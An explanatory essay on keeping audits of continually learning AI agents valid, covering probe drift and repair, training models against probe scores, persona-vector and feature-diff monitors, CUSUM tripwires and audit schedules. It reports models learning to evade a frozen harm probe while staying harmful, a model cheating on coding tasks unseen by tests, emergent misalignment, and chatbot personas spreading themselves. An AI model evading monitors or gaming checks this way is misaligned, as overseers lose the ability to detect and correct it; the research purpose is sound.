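A probe can be less accurate on a new set of problems even when the model hasn't changed. Bakker and Louizos trained probes to predict, from the first 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a model's solution, whether its final answer to a maths problem would be right. Ordinary probes had an AUC of 0.78 on the kind of problem they had trained on and 0.63 on a different set. If an auditor's readings get worse after an agent starts a new job, she has to find out whether the agent has changed or only its surroundings, which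 she can do by replaying the old test cases.

### When the signal moves and when it vanishes

Researchers report both that a probe's signal survives further training and that it disappears. These findings are compatible, because an old probe can fail in the same way whether the information it detected has moved or been lost. Suppose an agent's internal state consists of two numbers, the first representing contempt and the second loudness, and a probe for contempt reads the first. After further learning, the first number represents loudness and the second represents contempt. The old probe now measures loudness, but a new probe of the second number would detect contempt perfectly. If the second number had instead come to represent nothing, the old probe would give exactly the same readings, but no new probe could find contempt.

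More generally, suppose that learning turns each old state h into a new state Bh, where B is a matrix. If B can be undone, an auditor can recover the old probe's score from the new state:

w · B⁻¹(Bh) = w · h

If B flattens the direction that carried contempt, it has no inverse and the information is lost. The auditor can tell whether this has happened by training a new probe on the new states. Duan did this in 42 cells, and the new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. The information also survived in Dingeto's models, even though the old probes performed close to chance.

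Dingeto removed information from a model's internal states with a different kind of training, which moved each state closer to an approximate reconstruction that left out some of the original detail. Afterwards the model predicted text as well as before, but even newly trained probes did worse, so the missing detail hadn't just moved. This happened at every training strength Dingeto tried.

A simplified calculation shows why. Divide a state into a part p, which the reconstruction reproduces, and a remainder q, which it leaves out. Moving the state towards its reconstruction leaves p alone and shrinks q. If each step removes 1% of q, the amount left after n steps is

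qₙ = 0.99ⁿ q₀

After 300 steps only about 5% remains, and other variation in the states could easily mask it. An agent that learned by predicting the world wouldn't necessarily have such a training goal. But it might discard detail for another reason, such as to simplify its internal code, and its performance at work wouldn't reveal the loss.

Dingeto also tested whether information that a developer makes readable in advance stays readable. During further training of a language model with 160 million weights, Dingeto rewarded the model for keeping 64 chosen words easy to detect. New probes then detected with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99 whether those words had appeared in the recent text, compared with about 0.77 to 0.80 for a model without this training. Dingeto then removed the reward and kept training the model to predict text. The AUC fell to about 0.84 after 250 steps and about 0.80 after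 2,000, only slightly above the ordinary model.

Dingeto trained new probes at every stage, so the decline shows that the words themselves had become harder to read, not that an old probe had become outdated. The same decline occurred when the further training used the same kind of text as before, so new subject matter wasn't the cause. The model seems to have kept the words readable only while it was rewarded for doing so. This fits the earlier worry that nothing in Byrnes's design rewards the world-model for staying readable to the assessor.

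A linear probe only computes a weighted sum, so it may miss information that a more complex probe would find. "Vanished" therefore means that a particular kind of probe can no longer detect the concept. An auditor can try a more complex probe, but an assessor that is itself a simple weighted sum cannot detect the concept, whether or not the information is still there.

### Repairing a probe without new labels

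When the signal has only moved, an auditor can often recover it by realignment. Duan passed the same texts through the old and updated models and fitted a map from the new states to the old ones, much as Gallego and colleagues had realigned the monkeys' recordings. The texts didn't need to be labeled harmful or harmless, because fitting the map requires only knowing which states came from the same text. In 216 test cells, 105 probes didn't need repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. Duan's standard for a repair was generous, since a probe passed if it recovered half of what it had lost or rose above 0.70, but typical results were much better. Probes for personal information returned to an AUC of about 0.85 to 0.86, compared with 0.855 originally. The repair failed, as expected, when Duan mismatched the pairs or used a random rotation as the map.

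Dingeto restored probes in all nine cases, using about 7,000 pairs of states for each map. Some of these cases were harder than Duan's because the probe came from a separately trained model. Rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost accuracy. Recovering nearly all of it also required stretching and skewing the states along 16 to 64 directions. The theory section's model of a single arrow turning by 1.5 degrees a week is therefore too simple, and an auditor who measured only how far one concept had turned could miss much of the change.

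To use this method on a learning agent, the auditor would need to keep a copy of the agent from the day of the audit, or at least recordings of its internal states. A designer could also place such a map between the world-model and a frozen assessor, so that the assessor kept receiving states in the form it had learned. She would not need to collect new examples of contempt, but she would have to refit the map as the agent learned.

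As with brain recordings, realignment can mislead an auditor if the agent now understands the test material differently. For example, if the agent has come to regard teasing as friendly and the texts include many teasing remarks, the map would be fitted to translate the new friendly states back into the old hostile ones. The repaired probe might then detect an insult where the agent no longer perceives one. An auditor would need to compare the repaired probe with a newly trained one and with the agent's behaviour before trusting it.

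Bakker and Louizos tried to make probes that need less repair. They chose a few hundred reference examples and described each internal state by its angle to the states those examples produced:

r = (angle to example 1, angle to example 2, …, angle to example k)

The probe reads this list of angles instead of the original state. If further training rotated all the states together, the angles between them would stay the same and the probe would still work. After the fine-tuning on refusals, ordinary probes lost 0.05 to 0.10 in AUC, averaged over repeated runs. Probes that used angles and combined the same six layers (stages of processing) that Duan had read lost 0.001 to 0.04.

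The rigid-rotation idea doesn't fully explain this success. In the main experiment, Bakker and Louizos compared the updated model's states with reference states from the old model. If all the states had rotated together, recalculating the reference states with the updated model should have helped, but it often made no difference to the best probes and sometimes made them worse. Probes that used angles from one layer at a time did worse than ordinary probes on the larger model. Combining several layers may therefore matter at least as much as using reference examples.

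These probes often still worked when Bakker and Louizos moved them to a different model. One trained on a model with 1 billion weights reached an AUC of 0.95 on a 70-billion-weight model from the same family, almost as good as a probe trained on the larger model. But a probe that predicted correct maths answers in several other models did little better than guessing on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, with an AUC of 0.52. A new probe trained on that model reached 0.79, so the information was present in a form that the transferred probe couldn't use. The shared reference examples reduced the need for new probes, but the researchers still had to check on each model whether the transfer had worked.

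### Training a model on a probe's score

The experiments in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* come closest to an agent with an assessor, because the model learned from a score that a probe computed from its internal states. The experiments used two models that readily answered harmful requests. One had never learned to refuse, and the researchers had removed the other's ability to refuse. At each of 50 steps, a model wrote answers to 16 requests, the probe scored its internal states, and training adjusted the model to lower the scores that indicated harm. A penalty kept its answers to ordinary requests close to the original ones.

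When the researchers left the probe unchanged, the models soon stopped triggering it at all, but the harmfulness rating of their answers to harmful requests stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is the danger Yudkowsky describes, since the easiest way to lower the probe's score was to move the internal states away from the region it flags.

Updating the probe after every step worked much better. The answers became far less harmful, while the model's general abilities changed little. For each update, the researchers refitted the probe to the model's current states using the same 1,500 labelled answers, half of them harmful. Over the 50 steps, the probe's direction turned by up to about 90 degrees, which left it almost unrelated to the original. Training a completely new probe at each step worked about as well, which suggests that the improvement came from fitting the probe to the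 current states.

One of Byrnes's commenters suggested a procedure close to this one, but worried that the distinction might become too complex for a simple probe. That didn't happen here. After training with updated probes, new linear probes separated harmful from harmless text with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 in the original models.

The training pushed directly against the probe, which ordinary learning doesn't do, so the 90 degrees doesn't indicate a normal rate of drift. Byrnes's design is also meant to prevent such direct pressure. The experiment is evidence that regular correction from labelled examples can work even under unfavourable conditions, but it lasted only 50 steps. The researchers note that in some earlier experiments, training on a detector's score taught models to evade the detector, and they leave open whether their own method would survive stronger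 training.

### Changes in what a model tends to do

A probe can keep working while a model's disposition, what it tends to do in a given kind of situation, changes. In Duan's experiments, the probes for unsafe requests mostly kept working after fine-tuning that taught the models how to respond to such requests. A working probe showed that the model could still tell an unsafe request from a safe one, but not whether it would refuse. Similarly, an auditor who finds that an agent still recognises contempt has yet to test what the agent does about it.

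The clearest change in a general disposition comes from an honesty experiment in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*. The researchers trained a 14-billion-weight reasoning model for 30 steps against updated deception probes, using prompts that instructed it to deceive. The test prompts came from a separate benchmark, which first establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else. The model's honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe, and its general abilities stayed about the same.

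One test prompt demanded an article proving that the *T. rex* had never existed. The original model wrote it, but the retrained model objected that the claim was false and the fossils were real. The researchers picked the best version of each model using its score on the same 100 test prompts, so they probably overstated the gains somewhat. Even so, after only 30 steps, the change spread beyond the situations used in training. If a short period of training can make a model more honest in new situations, we should expect that a similar period with bad incentives could make it less honest.

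Researchers have also seen harmful changes spread. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that this has many unexpected triggers, and an agent's customers could supply some of them after release. It also mentions researchers who trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs that an AI had done it. An agent that did such work every day might learn only a writing style, or it might become more willing to help people deceive each other. The essay raises the second possibility but gives no evidence that it happened.

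Training can also remove a bad behaviour without producing the intended one. The models trained against updated probes for harmful text explicitly refused dangerous requests in at most 1% of their answers. When a user asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one model explained that a "bomb" is a tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other answers were placeholders or broken text. The answers were rated less harmful, but a user whose innocent question sounded dangerous might get an equally useless reply.

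This resembles Byrnes's example of the man who avoids his miserable friend Ahmed. The penalty discouraged one kind of internal state but didn't specify what the model should do instead, and misreading the request was one way to avoid the penalty. In one such recipe, the word "bomb" still scored highest on a new probe. An auditor who checked only for harm, or only whether the model still represented the dangerous meaning, would have missed how the model now handled such requests.

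### Dispositions that last

Large internal changes don't always alter behaviour. When the researchers trained models against a frozen probe, the internal states changed enough that the probe stopped firing, but the models kept complying with harmful requests. The disposition persisted through 50 steps of training meant to remove it. As with the mice that kept their fear of an odour, someone relying only on the old probe would have been misled, in this case into thinking that a dangerous tendency had gone.

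A disposition can also last in one model and fail in another that behaves similarly. The researchers tested this with abliteration, which finds the internal direction associated with refusing and removes it. In an ordinary safety-trained model, the harmfulness rating rose from 0.09 to 0.76. In the models trained against updated probes, it changed by no more than 0.07. These models hardly ever refused before the test, so the technique had little to remove. The ratings before the test could not have shown which model's good behaviour was easier to undo. However, abliteration edits the weights directly and doesn't show how either model would respond to months of new experience.

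Agents can also pick up experience from one another. If several agents share a memory store, one could write down a conclusion about its goals that the others then adopt. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes an early version of this in chatbots, where certain personas persuaded users to share prompts that recreated them in other conversations. An agent could therefore acquire a new disposition without doing the kind of work that would normally produce it, so an auditor would need to know what the agent had read in the shared memory as well as what had happened to it.

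The essay suggests that developers might counter such changes by giving a learning agent a little character training (training in its intended values and manner) every day before it returns to work. The closest evidence comes from Dingeto's attempt to keep words readable, in which rewarding readability at only every tenth training step preserved most of it. The AUC was 0.85 to 0.90 after 2,000 steps, compared with about 0.80 when the reward stopped. Occasional maintenance may therefore be enough to keep a concept available to a probe or an assessor. But keeping a concept readable doesn't ensure that the model acts on it. When Dingeto altered the internal states that carried the readable words, the model's behaviour hardly changed.

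## Warning signals for changes in an agent's internal representations

A full audit needs many test situations, freshly trained probes and interventions on the agent's activity, so an auditor would want something easier to measure between audits. A tripwire is a measured quantity with a preset limit, and crossing the limit triggers a pause or a new audit. Changes that invalidate the audit should push the quantity past its limit, and ordinary learning should not. The tripwire doesn't have to show what has gone wrong. Most of the evidence on tripwires comes from language models that researchers measured before, during and after fine-tuning.

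### Distance from the old activity

On the day of the audit, an auditor could record the agent's internal activity on a fixed set of inputs, such as 1,000 short scenes. Later, she could replay the same inputs and measure how much the activity has changed. She would need no labels and no theory about which concepts matter.

The plain distance counts every change, even one that leaves the scenes in the same arrangement relative to each other. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced, compares only the arrangement. After subtracting the average activity, let K_ij be the dot product of the old activity on scenes i and j, which is large when the two are similar. Let L_ij be the same quantity for the new activity. Then

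CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²)

The result is 1 if the pattern of similarities is unchanged and close to 0 if the old and new patterns have nothing in common. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) explains that reordering the neurons, rotating all the states together or scaling them equally does not change the result.

CKA therefore can't detect one of the ways an audit stops being valid. When the numbers for contempt and loudness swapped places in the earlier example, the old probe began to measure loudness, but CKA would still be exactly 1. The plain distance would detect the swap, but it would also raise a false alarm if everything had rotated and both the probe and the assessor had adjusted to the rotation. An auditor could track both numbers. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) did something similar and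 found that fine-tuning both moved a model's internal states and rearranged them relative to each other.

Other measures also have faults. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, describes how researchers reduced the centered kernel alignment (CKA) between two identical sets of states almost to zero by moving a single example, without making the classes harder to separate. In *The Geometric Canary* (2026), which added increasing noise to 26 language models, CKA was never the first measure to detect the change. A measure that first rotates one set of states to fit the other raised false alarms in 38.7% of stable cases, compared with 6.5% for the measure the paper favours. The survey found no measure that consistently outperformed the rest.

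A better measure of distance wouldn't solve a more basic problem: harmless training can change a model more than harmful training does. *Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this by comparing ordinary training on harmless tasks with harmful training under a limit that kept the model close to its original state. The ordinary training moved the model's weights and internal representations further. The harmful training increased harmful behaviour several-fold while the distance stayed almost flat. A tripwire based on distance would have missed the harmful change unless its threshold was so low that the harmless training also set it off.

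Lu and colleagues imposed the limit deliberately, so their result proves that measuring distance can miss a dangerous change, but it doesn't show how often that would happen. The result fits the argument in *Drift-Constrained Optimization* (2026) that when a model can move only a limited distance, the direction it moves determines the effect of training.

The normal amount of movement also differs between learning systems. In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, Si and Qin (2026) trained networks on a series of tasks and found that drift depended on the method used to protect old knowledge, so a limit that suits one agent may not suit another. Forcing the old representations to stay in place reduced drift but made later tasks harder to learn. A designer who did this to stop a distance alarm from going off would therefore reduce the agent's ability to learn.

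### Movement in a chosen direction

An auditor who knows which changes would worry her can measure movement in those directions only. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic described persona vectors, directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as flattery or malice. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a plain-language description of the trait is enough to extract one automatically. In the usual construction, the vector is a difference between averages:

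v = (average activity with the trait) − (average activity without it)

The tripwire then measures how far the model has moved along v since the audit:

shift = (average activity now − average activity then) · v / |v|

For an agent with a compassion reward, she might choose directions for indifference, contempt and eagerness for easy approval.

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tested this approach on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Before fine-tuning, they extracted seven directions: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, willingness to accept correction, sycophancy and confidence. During fine-tuning, they paused every ten steps, ran 115 neutral prompts and recorded movement along each direction. Some of the training data caused emergent misalignment. The team called a checkpoint (a saved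 stage of training) dangerous if more than 6% of its scored answers were misaligned. They calibrated their monitors on four datasets and tested them on three others, which gave 468 checkpoints, 217 of them dangerous.

| What the monitor measured | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Total distance moved | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Movement along one "evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |
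| Movement along all seven directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |

The choice of directions mattered as well as their number. A version of the monitor that used seven style directions, such as humour, formality and warmth, missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints. In another experiment, Nghiem and colleagues trained models on dangerous or harmless answers to the same questions. In two of the models, the harmless training caused 65% to 72% as much movement as the dangerous training, but across all four models the monitor flagged only 0.9% of safe checkpoints.

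In 16 of 24 dangerous runs, the monitor gave its first alarm at the same checkpoint where the behaviour crossed the limit. It gave the alarm earlier in four runs and later in the other four. The monitor is useful mainly because it takes fewer resources than testing the model's behaviour at every checkpoint.

The monitor also worked only near the conditions in which the researchers had calibrated it. When they applied it unchanged to one larger model, it missed every dangerous checkpoint, and after recalibration it still missed 16.4%. It also failed on models that were already misaligned at the start, and recalibration didn't make it comparably reliable on them. When the researchers left out every dataset that had made all four models dangerous, the monitor missed 68% of dangerous checkpoints. This is a serious obstacle for a social reward, since nobody has recordings of such a reward becoming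 attached to the wrong concept. To get them, designers would probably have to build test agents and make their attachments fail on purpose.

Like other probes, a persona vector can become outdated. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) measured how far fine-tuning had moved a model along a direction that separates its usual assistant persona from other roles. The shift was about 0.06 standard deviations along the original direction but about 0.63 along a direction refitted to the fine-tuned model, so an auditor using the original direction would have seen almost no change.

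A direction's name can also mislead her. In the same experiments, the direction for sycophancy, which ought to show whether a model pushes back against the user, detected this with an AUC of only 0.57. By comparison, a direction called "impolite" distinguished contemptuous answers from others with an AUC of 0.98.

Some directions do last. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that persona vectors from an early stage of training still changed the finished model's behaviour when added to its activations. This shows that pushing the model along an old direction still has an effect, but not that the direction still accurately measures how far the model has moved along it by itself.

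### Comparing features before and after learning

Model diffing compares a model before and after an update to find out what changed. The common method uses a sparse autoencoder, which learns a large dictionary of features and describes each internal state as a combination of a few of them. A person can often name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) keeps one dictionary fixed for the whole of training and defines the drift of a feature f as

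Δ_f = (average activation of f after training) − (average activation of f before)

It also checks which features rise and fall with the reward. An auditor could use this to catch an assessor that is switching to a different concept. If the social reward started to follow the feature for "ticked box" more closely than the feature for "satisfied customer", she would have good reason to repeat the audit.

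Comparing a model's features can reveal changes that look small when whole states are compared. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned a model with 1 billion weights on a reasoning task. In a late layer, the states before and after fine-tuning had a cosine similarity of 0.96, but the similarity of their features was only 0.557. Part of this drop may come from the sparse autoencoder used to extract the features, which Chopra didn't retrain. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), sparse autoencoders, like probes, become less accurate at later checkpoints.

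In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used model diffing to find out why training GPT-4o on bad advice made it misbehave more generally. They ranked 2.1 million features by how much their activation had increased after the training and selected 1,000 candidates. They strengthened each candidate in the original model to see whether this caused misbehaviour, then weakened the most promising ones in the retrained models to see whether misbehaviour decreased. These tests left ten features. The most influential, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responded to toxic speech by morally questionable characters.

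The toxic persona feature detected smaller proportions of bad training examples than Wang and colleagues' behavioural test did. They trained separate models on different mixtures of good and bad examples. With only 5% bad examples, the feature was already clearly more active, but the models still scored 0% for misbehaviour. Misbehaviour appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for computer code. Because the experiment compared separate models, it doesn't show how much earlier the feature would give a warning during a single training run.

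Wang and colleagues already knew what misbehaviour they were looking for, which an auditor might not. When they ranked the features without using their misbehaviour test, the toxic persona and three features for sarcasm were still among the top 100, but someone would have had to recognise their importance. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) examined the features that similar training had changed most. Most concerned things like prompt structure or particular words. Features for empathetic language and responding to a crisis had weakened, but an auditor of compassion could easily overlook them in such a list. Finding an unknown problem is hard even for experts. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes contests in which teams had to uncover 52 hidden biases in a reward model, and some failed after tens of hours.

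Model diffing also produces false alarms. Barez and colleagues point out that features can drift, and different parts of a network can take over a task, while the ability stays the same. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) shows that some methods can label a feature as new when it was present but weaker in the old model.

### The reward's response to standing tests

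The most direct warning signal is a change in the social reward itself. The auditor regularly presents a standing set of test situations to a copy of the agent and records the reward. She switches off the copy's learning so that neither the agent nor its assessor can learn from the tests.

The tests should separate the intended concept from its likely substitutes. For the agent that serves customers, they might include a satisfied customer who forgets to tick the box and a dissatisfied one who ticks it by mistake. Suppose the average reward starts at 0.9 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, then changes to 0.6 and 0.5. The gap has shrunk from 0.8 to 0.1, so the box now affects the reward almost as much as satisfaction does. This measurement works even if every probe is out of date.

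But the reward can give the right response for the wrong reason. *Recursive Governance* (2026) describes an imaginary lending agent that keeps approving 73% of applications although its reasons for approving them have changed. Similarly, a social reward might pass every test for contempt by responding only to the cold tone of voice that came with it. Wang and colleagues' main misbehaviour test missed an internal change in a real model. After they trained the model to cheat on programming tasks, it scored 0% on the test, although its toxic persona feature was more active than before.

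| Tripwire | Probe no longer reads the concept | Assessor responds to a different concept | Concept covers different things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance on reference inputs | Plain distance usually reacts; CKA misses a rotation | Misses it if only the assessor's weights changed | Reacts only if the inputs include affected cases |
| Movement in a chosen direction | Can become outdated in the same way as the probe | Misses it if only the assessor's weights changed | Reacts only if the average activity moves in that direction |
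| Comparison of features | May show that the old features have moved | Can show it if the comparison includes the reward | May show features responding to new inputs |
| Reward on standing tests | Doesn't test the probe | Shows it if the tests separate the two concepts | Misses it without cases near the concept's edge |

### Detecting a small change in noisy readings

All of these measurements vary a little from one check to the next. An auditor who reacted to every unusual reading would raise many false alarms, but if she waited for an extreme one, she could miss a small, lasting change. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) rule, which the statistician E. S. Page published in the 1950s, addresses this by adding up weak evidence over many checks.

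Let f₀(x) be the probability of a reading x if nothing has changed, and f₁(x) its probability after the change the auditor wants to detect. She starts with S₀ = 0 and updates the sum after each check:

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + ln[f₁(xₙ) / f₀(xₙ)])

Readings that fit the change better increase the sum Sₙ, while readings that fit the old situation better reduce it, though never below zero. She raises an alarm when Sₙ reaches a limit b.

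Suppose the readings follow a bell curve and she wants to detect an increase of one standard deviation. A reading x standard deviations above the old average then adds x − 0.5 to the sum. Readings of 0.3, 1.4, 0.9 and 1.6 give sums of 0, 0.9, 1.3 and 2.4. No single reading is remarkable, but the sum is rising. If the readings are independent and she knows both probabilities, no rule with the same rate of false alarms has a shorter worst-case delay. *Asymptotically Optimal Change Detection for Unnormalized Pre- and Post-Change Distributions* (2024) attributes the proof to George Moustakides, who published it in 1986.

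*Sequential change-point detection* (2022) gives the approximate price of avoiding false alarms:

expected delay ≈ ln(mean number of checks between false alarms) / information per check

The information per check measures how easily a single reading distinguishes the new situation from the old. For a bell curve that shifts by δ standard deviations, it is δ²/2. If the auditor accepts one false alarm per 10,000 checks, the natural logarithm of 10,000 is 9.2. A shift of one standard deviation provides 0.5 units of information per check and takes about 18 checks to detect (9.2/0.5). A shift of 0.2 provides 0.02 units and takes about 460 (9.2/0.02). With daily checks, the larger shift takes less than three weeks to detect and the smaller one takes about 15 months.

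Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about five checks to the delay in detecting the larger shift, whereas halving the size of the shift quadruples the delay.

The formula works best when false alarms are extremely rare. With the limit set to give exactly one false alarm per 10,000 checks, a more accurate calculation gives delays of about 15 and 220 checks. An auditor who reacted only to single extreme readings, at the same false alarm rate, would need about 300 and 4,600 checks.

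She also has to choose in advance what size of shift to look for. A CUSUM designed for a shift of one standard deviation needs about 890 checks to detect a shift of 0.2, because most readings still fit the old situation better than the larger shift. One designed for 0.2 detects the larger shift in about 29 checks, compared with 15 for the first design. If she is unsure, designing for the small shift risks less delay.

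The rule can also detect gradual drift. Suppose the auditor tests the frozen assessor from the theory section every week, and the assessor fails in week 31. A single test varies by 0.05, and she uses a CUSUM with a limit of 9.2, designed to detect a fall of one standard deviation. The sum would reach the limit around week 19, leaving her about 12 weeks to act. She would get this warning only if her tests still activated the right concept.

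Checking more often doesn't always provide more information. If the auditor replays the same scenes every hour to an agent that has hardly changed, the random errors will be almost the same each time. The simple formula treats each reading as new evidence, so it would underestimate both the false alarms and the delay. *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2017) examines how such rules perform when each reading depends partly on the last.

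### Who decides the right answers?

Standing tests need an answer key, and the agent may learn things that make the key out of date. Suppose the key lists a recording of somebody crying as something that should trigger the compassion reward. Once the agent learns to recognise recordings, the reward stays at zero and the test gives a warning, although the agent's concept of a person may have improved.

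Some answers depend on facts the auditor can check, such as whether a voice was a recording or whether a remark hurt a customer. Others depend on what the designers wanted. If the agent comes to distinguish several kinds of distress that people have always grouped together, no measurement can settle which of them compassion should cover. Someone has to decide, and that person may not understand the distinction as well as the agent does.

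Wang and colleagues warn that as models become more capable than people, it may become hard to give them a reliable training signal, and that models that learn to cheat without being caught may go on to misbehave more broadly. An answer key has the same problem, because an assessor that had learned to exploit its designers' mistakes could also satisfy a key that contained those mistakes.

An old copy of the agent could provide answers with little effort. It would use the concepts that the auditor approved, but it would mark every later improvement as an error, so it is better suited to finding disagreements for a person to examine. Another AI could also act as a judge. Nghiem and colleagues used GPT-4o to score their models' answers, and a second model from a different company classified all 36 test runs the same way, though the two agreed less closely about individual answers. Their agreement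 is reassuring, but both models learned largely from human writing and could share its mistakes.

Changing the answer key also makes new measurements hard to compare with earlier ones. If the auditor replaced half the tests at once, the average reward might jump even though the agent hadn't changed, and the CUSUM would count the jump as evidence of a change in the agent. She could avoid this by running the old and new tests together for a while and estimating a new normal range before retiring the old tests.

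### Warnings that become training signals

A tripwire becomes less informative when developers use it to train the agent, because the agent may learn to evade it, as the models trained against a frozen probe did. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who calls training on an inspection tool "The Most Forbidden Technique".

Developers can add the persona vector for an unwanted trait to a model's activations during fine-tuning, so that fitting the data no longer requires the model to shift in that direction. This may prevent the trait from developing. However, a lack of movement along the vector afterwards is weak evidence that the trait is absent, because the developers intervened to prevent that movement.

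A warning signal can become less informative even if it is never used in the training calculation. Suppose 10% of proposed updates would damage the attachment, and a tripwire catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 2% of the harmless ones. The developers discard every flagged update and try another. About 1.1% of the updates they accept are damaging, down from 10% of those proposed. But after 100 accepted updates, they should still expect about one damaging change. The lack of alarms on those 100 updates can't tell them whether one occurred, because they accepted only updates that raised no alarm.

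Byrnes's design makes this problem hard to avoid for the social reward, because the reward is meant to train the agent's desires. An agent could learn to turn its attention away from suffering without the standing tests detecting it, because the tests put suffering directly in front of the agent and the reward would respond as before. The auditor should therefore also record how often the reward fires during ordinary work. A steady decline while the test results stay the same would suggest this kind of avoidance.

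The auditor could also keep a private set of test situations and directions that nobody uses to train the agent or choose between updates. One commenter on Byrnes's post described a similar rule for training runs, in which developers examine what a system has learned only at the end, then accept it, edit it or start again. Starting again still makes the check somewhat less informative, since developers who repeat the process until a system passes are selecting for systems that pass. Once a private test has led to a correction, the auditor needs a new test to see whether the correction worked.

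## How often to repeat the audit

A tripwire can miss a change, so an auditor also needs a rule for when to repeat the full audit even if no tripwire has gone off. She could repeat it on a fixed schedule, after the agent has learned a certain amount, or after events such as a weight update or a move to a new kind of work.

### Calendar, amount learned or events

A calendar schedule is easy to plan and enforce, and it suits an agent that learns at a steady pace. But if an agent sat idle one month and learned from a year's worth of customer complaints the next, it would still be audited once in each month.

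Scheduling audits by the number of interactions instead of days would avoid this. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a simulation by Lam and colleagues in which agents' behaviour diverged significantly after about 1,000 interactions, a figure the survey treats as only an order of magnitude. An agent would reach that number in 20 days at 50 conversations a day, or in one day at 1,000. The simulated agents also diverged faster when their experiences varied more, so 1,000 similar complaints may change an agent less than 1,000 conversations with many kinds of people.

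How often to repeat the audit also depends on the training method. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) compared training methods on 15 aspects of alignment, including some related to safety and factual accuracy. Supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example answers, caused the largest and fastest changes. Reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check improved performance with much smaller changes. An auditor who scheduled audits by the number of training examples would therefore need a different number for each method.

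With an event-based schedule, she would repeat the audit after anything likely to break the attachment. Fine-tuning damaged Duan's probes far more often than compression did, so she might repeat the audit after fine-tuning and run only a quick test after compression. Duan's failure predictor could help her rank updates if she had enough past failures to train it on. But a continually learning agent may have no distinct updates to rank. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, drift can build up over hundreds or thousands of interactions without a detectable anomaly at any single step.

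Some events that call for a new audit happen outside the agent. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, points out that regulations and cultural norms change, and that people discover new kinds of failure. If the designers decided that compassion should extend to animals, an agent that had learned nothing since its last audit might fail the next one.

An auditor could combine two schedules, as car makers do when they ask for a service every 12 months or 10,000 miles, whichever comes first. She could also list events that would bring the next audit forward. She would still have to choose the interval for each schedule.

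### The simplest inspection rule

Suppose that an audit costs c, that the attachment fails at a rate of r per day, and that each day on which nobody notices the failure costs k. The auditor checks every T days, and each audit finds any failure and leads to a repair. If T is fairly short, the chance of a failure between two audits is about rT. The failure is about equally likely to happen at any point in between, so it goes unnoticed for an average of T/2 days. The expected loss between audits is therefore about rT × T/2 × k. Adding the cost of one audit and dividing by T gives

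daily cost ≈ c/T + krT/2

Less frequent audits reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at

T = √(2c/(kr))

Suppose an audit costs $8,000, each day a failure goes unnoticed costs $4,000, and the failure rate is 1% a day. The best interval between audits is then √(2 × 8,000 / (4,000 × 0.01)) = 20 days, at a total cost of $800 a day.

Moderate mistakes in choosing the interval don't matter much. Auditing every 10 days or every 40 days would cost 1.0 a day, only 25% more than the best schedule. Because of the square root, an estimate of r that is four times too high or too low only halves or doubles the interval.

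However, the cheapest schedule doesn't always keep the audit valid. In this example, the agent would have an unnoticed failure on about 9% of days. Fazl Barez writes in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) that the evaluation of a learning system has a half-life, and that evaluators should report how long they expect their results to hold. At a failure rate of 1% a day, the half-life would be 69 days. The real half-life could be very different, because nobody has measured the failure rate r for an agent with a social reward.

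### Estimating the failure rate

A short record without failures is weak evidence. If an agent's attachment has lasted D days, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the daily failure rate r is below about 3/D. After 30 days, r could still be as high as 10%, and the auditor would need to repeat the audit every six days. After 300 days, the limit falls to 1% and the interval rises to 20 days. A cautious auditor would therefore start with frequent audits and space them out as the record grew.

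She could gather evidence faster by studying several copies of the system in a simulation. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose sandboxes in which copies do long sequences of realistic work. At regular intervals, the evaluators would switch off learning and test how each copy had changed. Ten copies observed for 30 simulated days each would provide 300 days of experience. The evaluators could also use the records to train a monitor that predicts how a deployed copy will change next.

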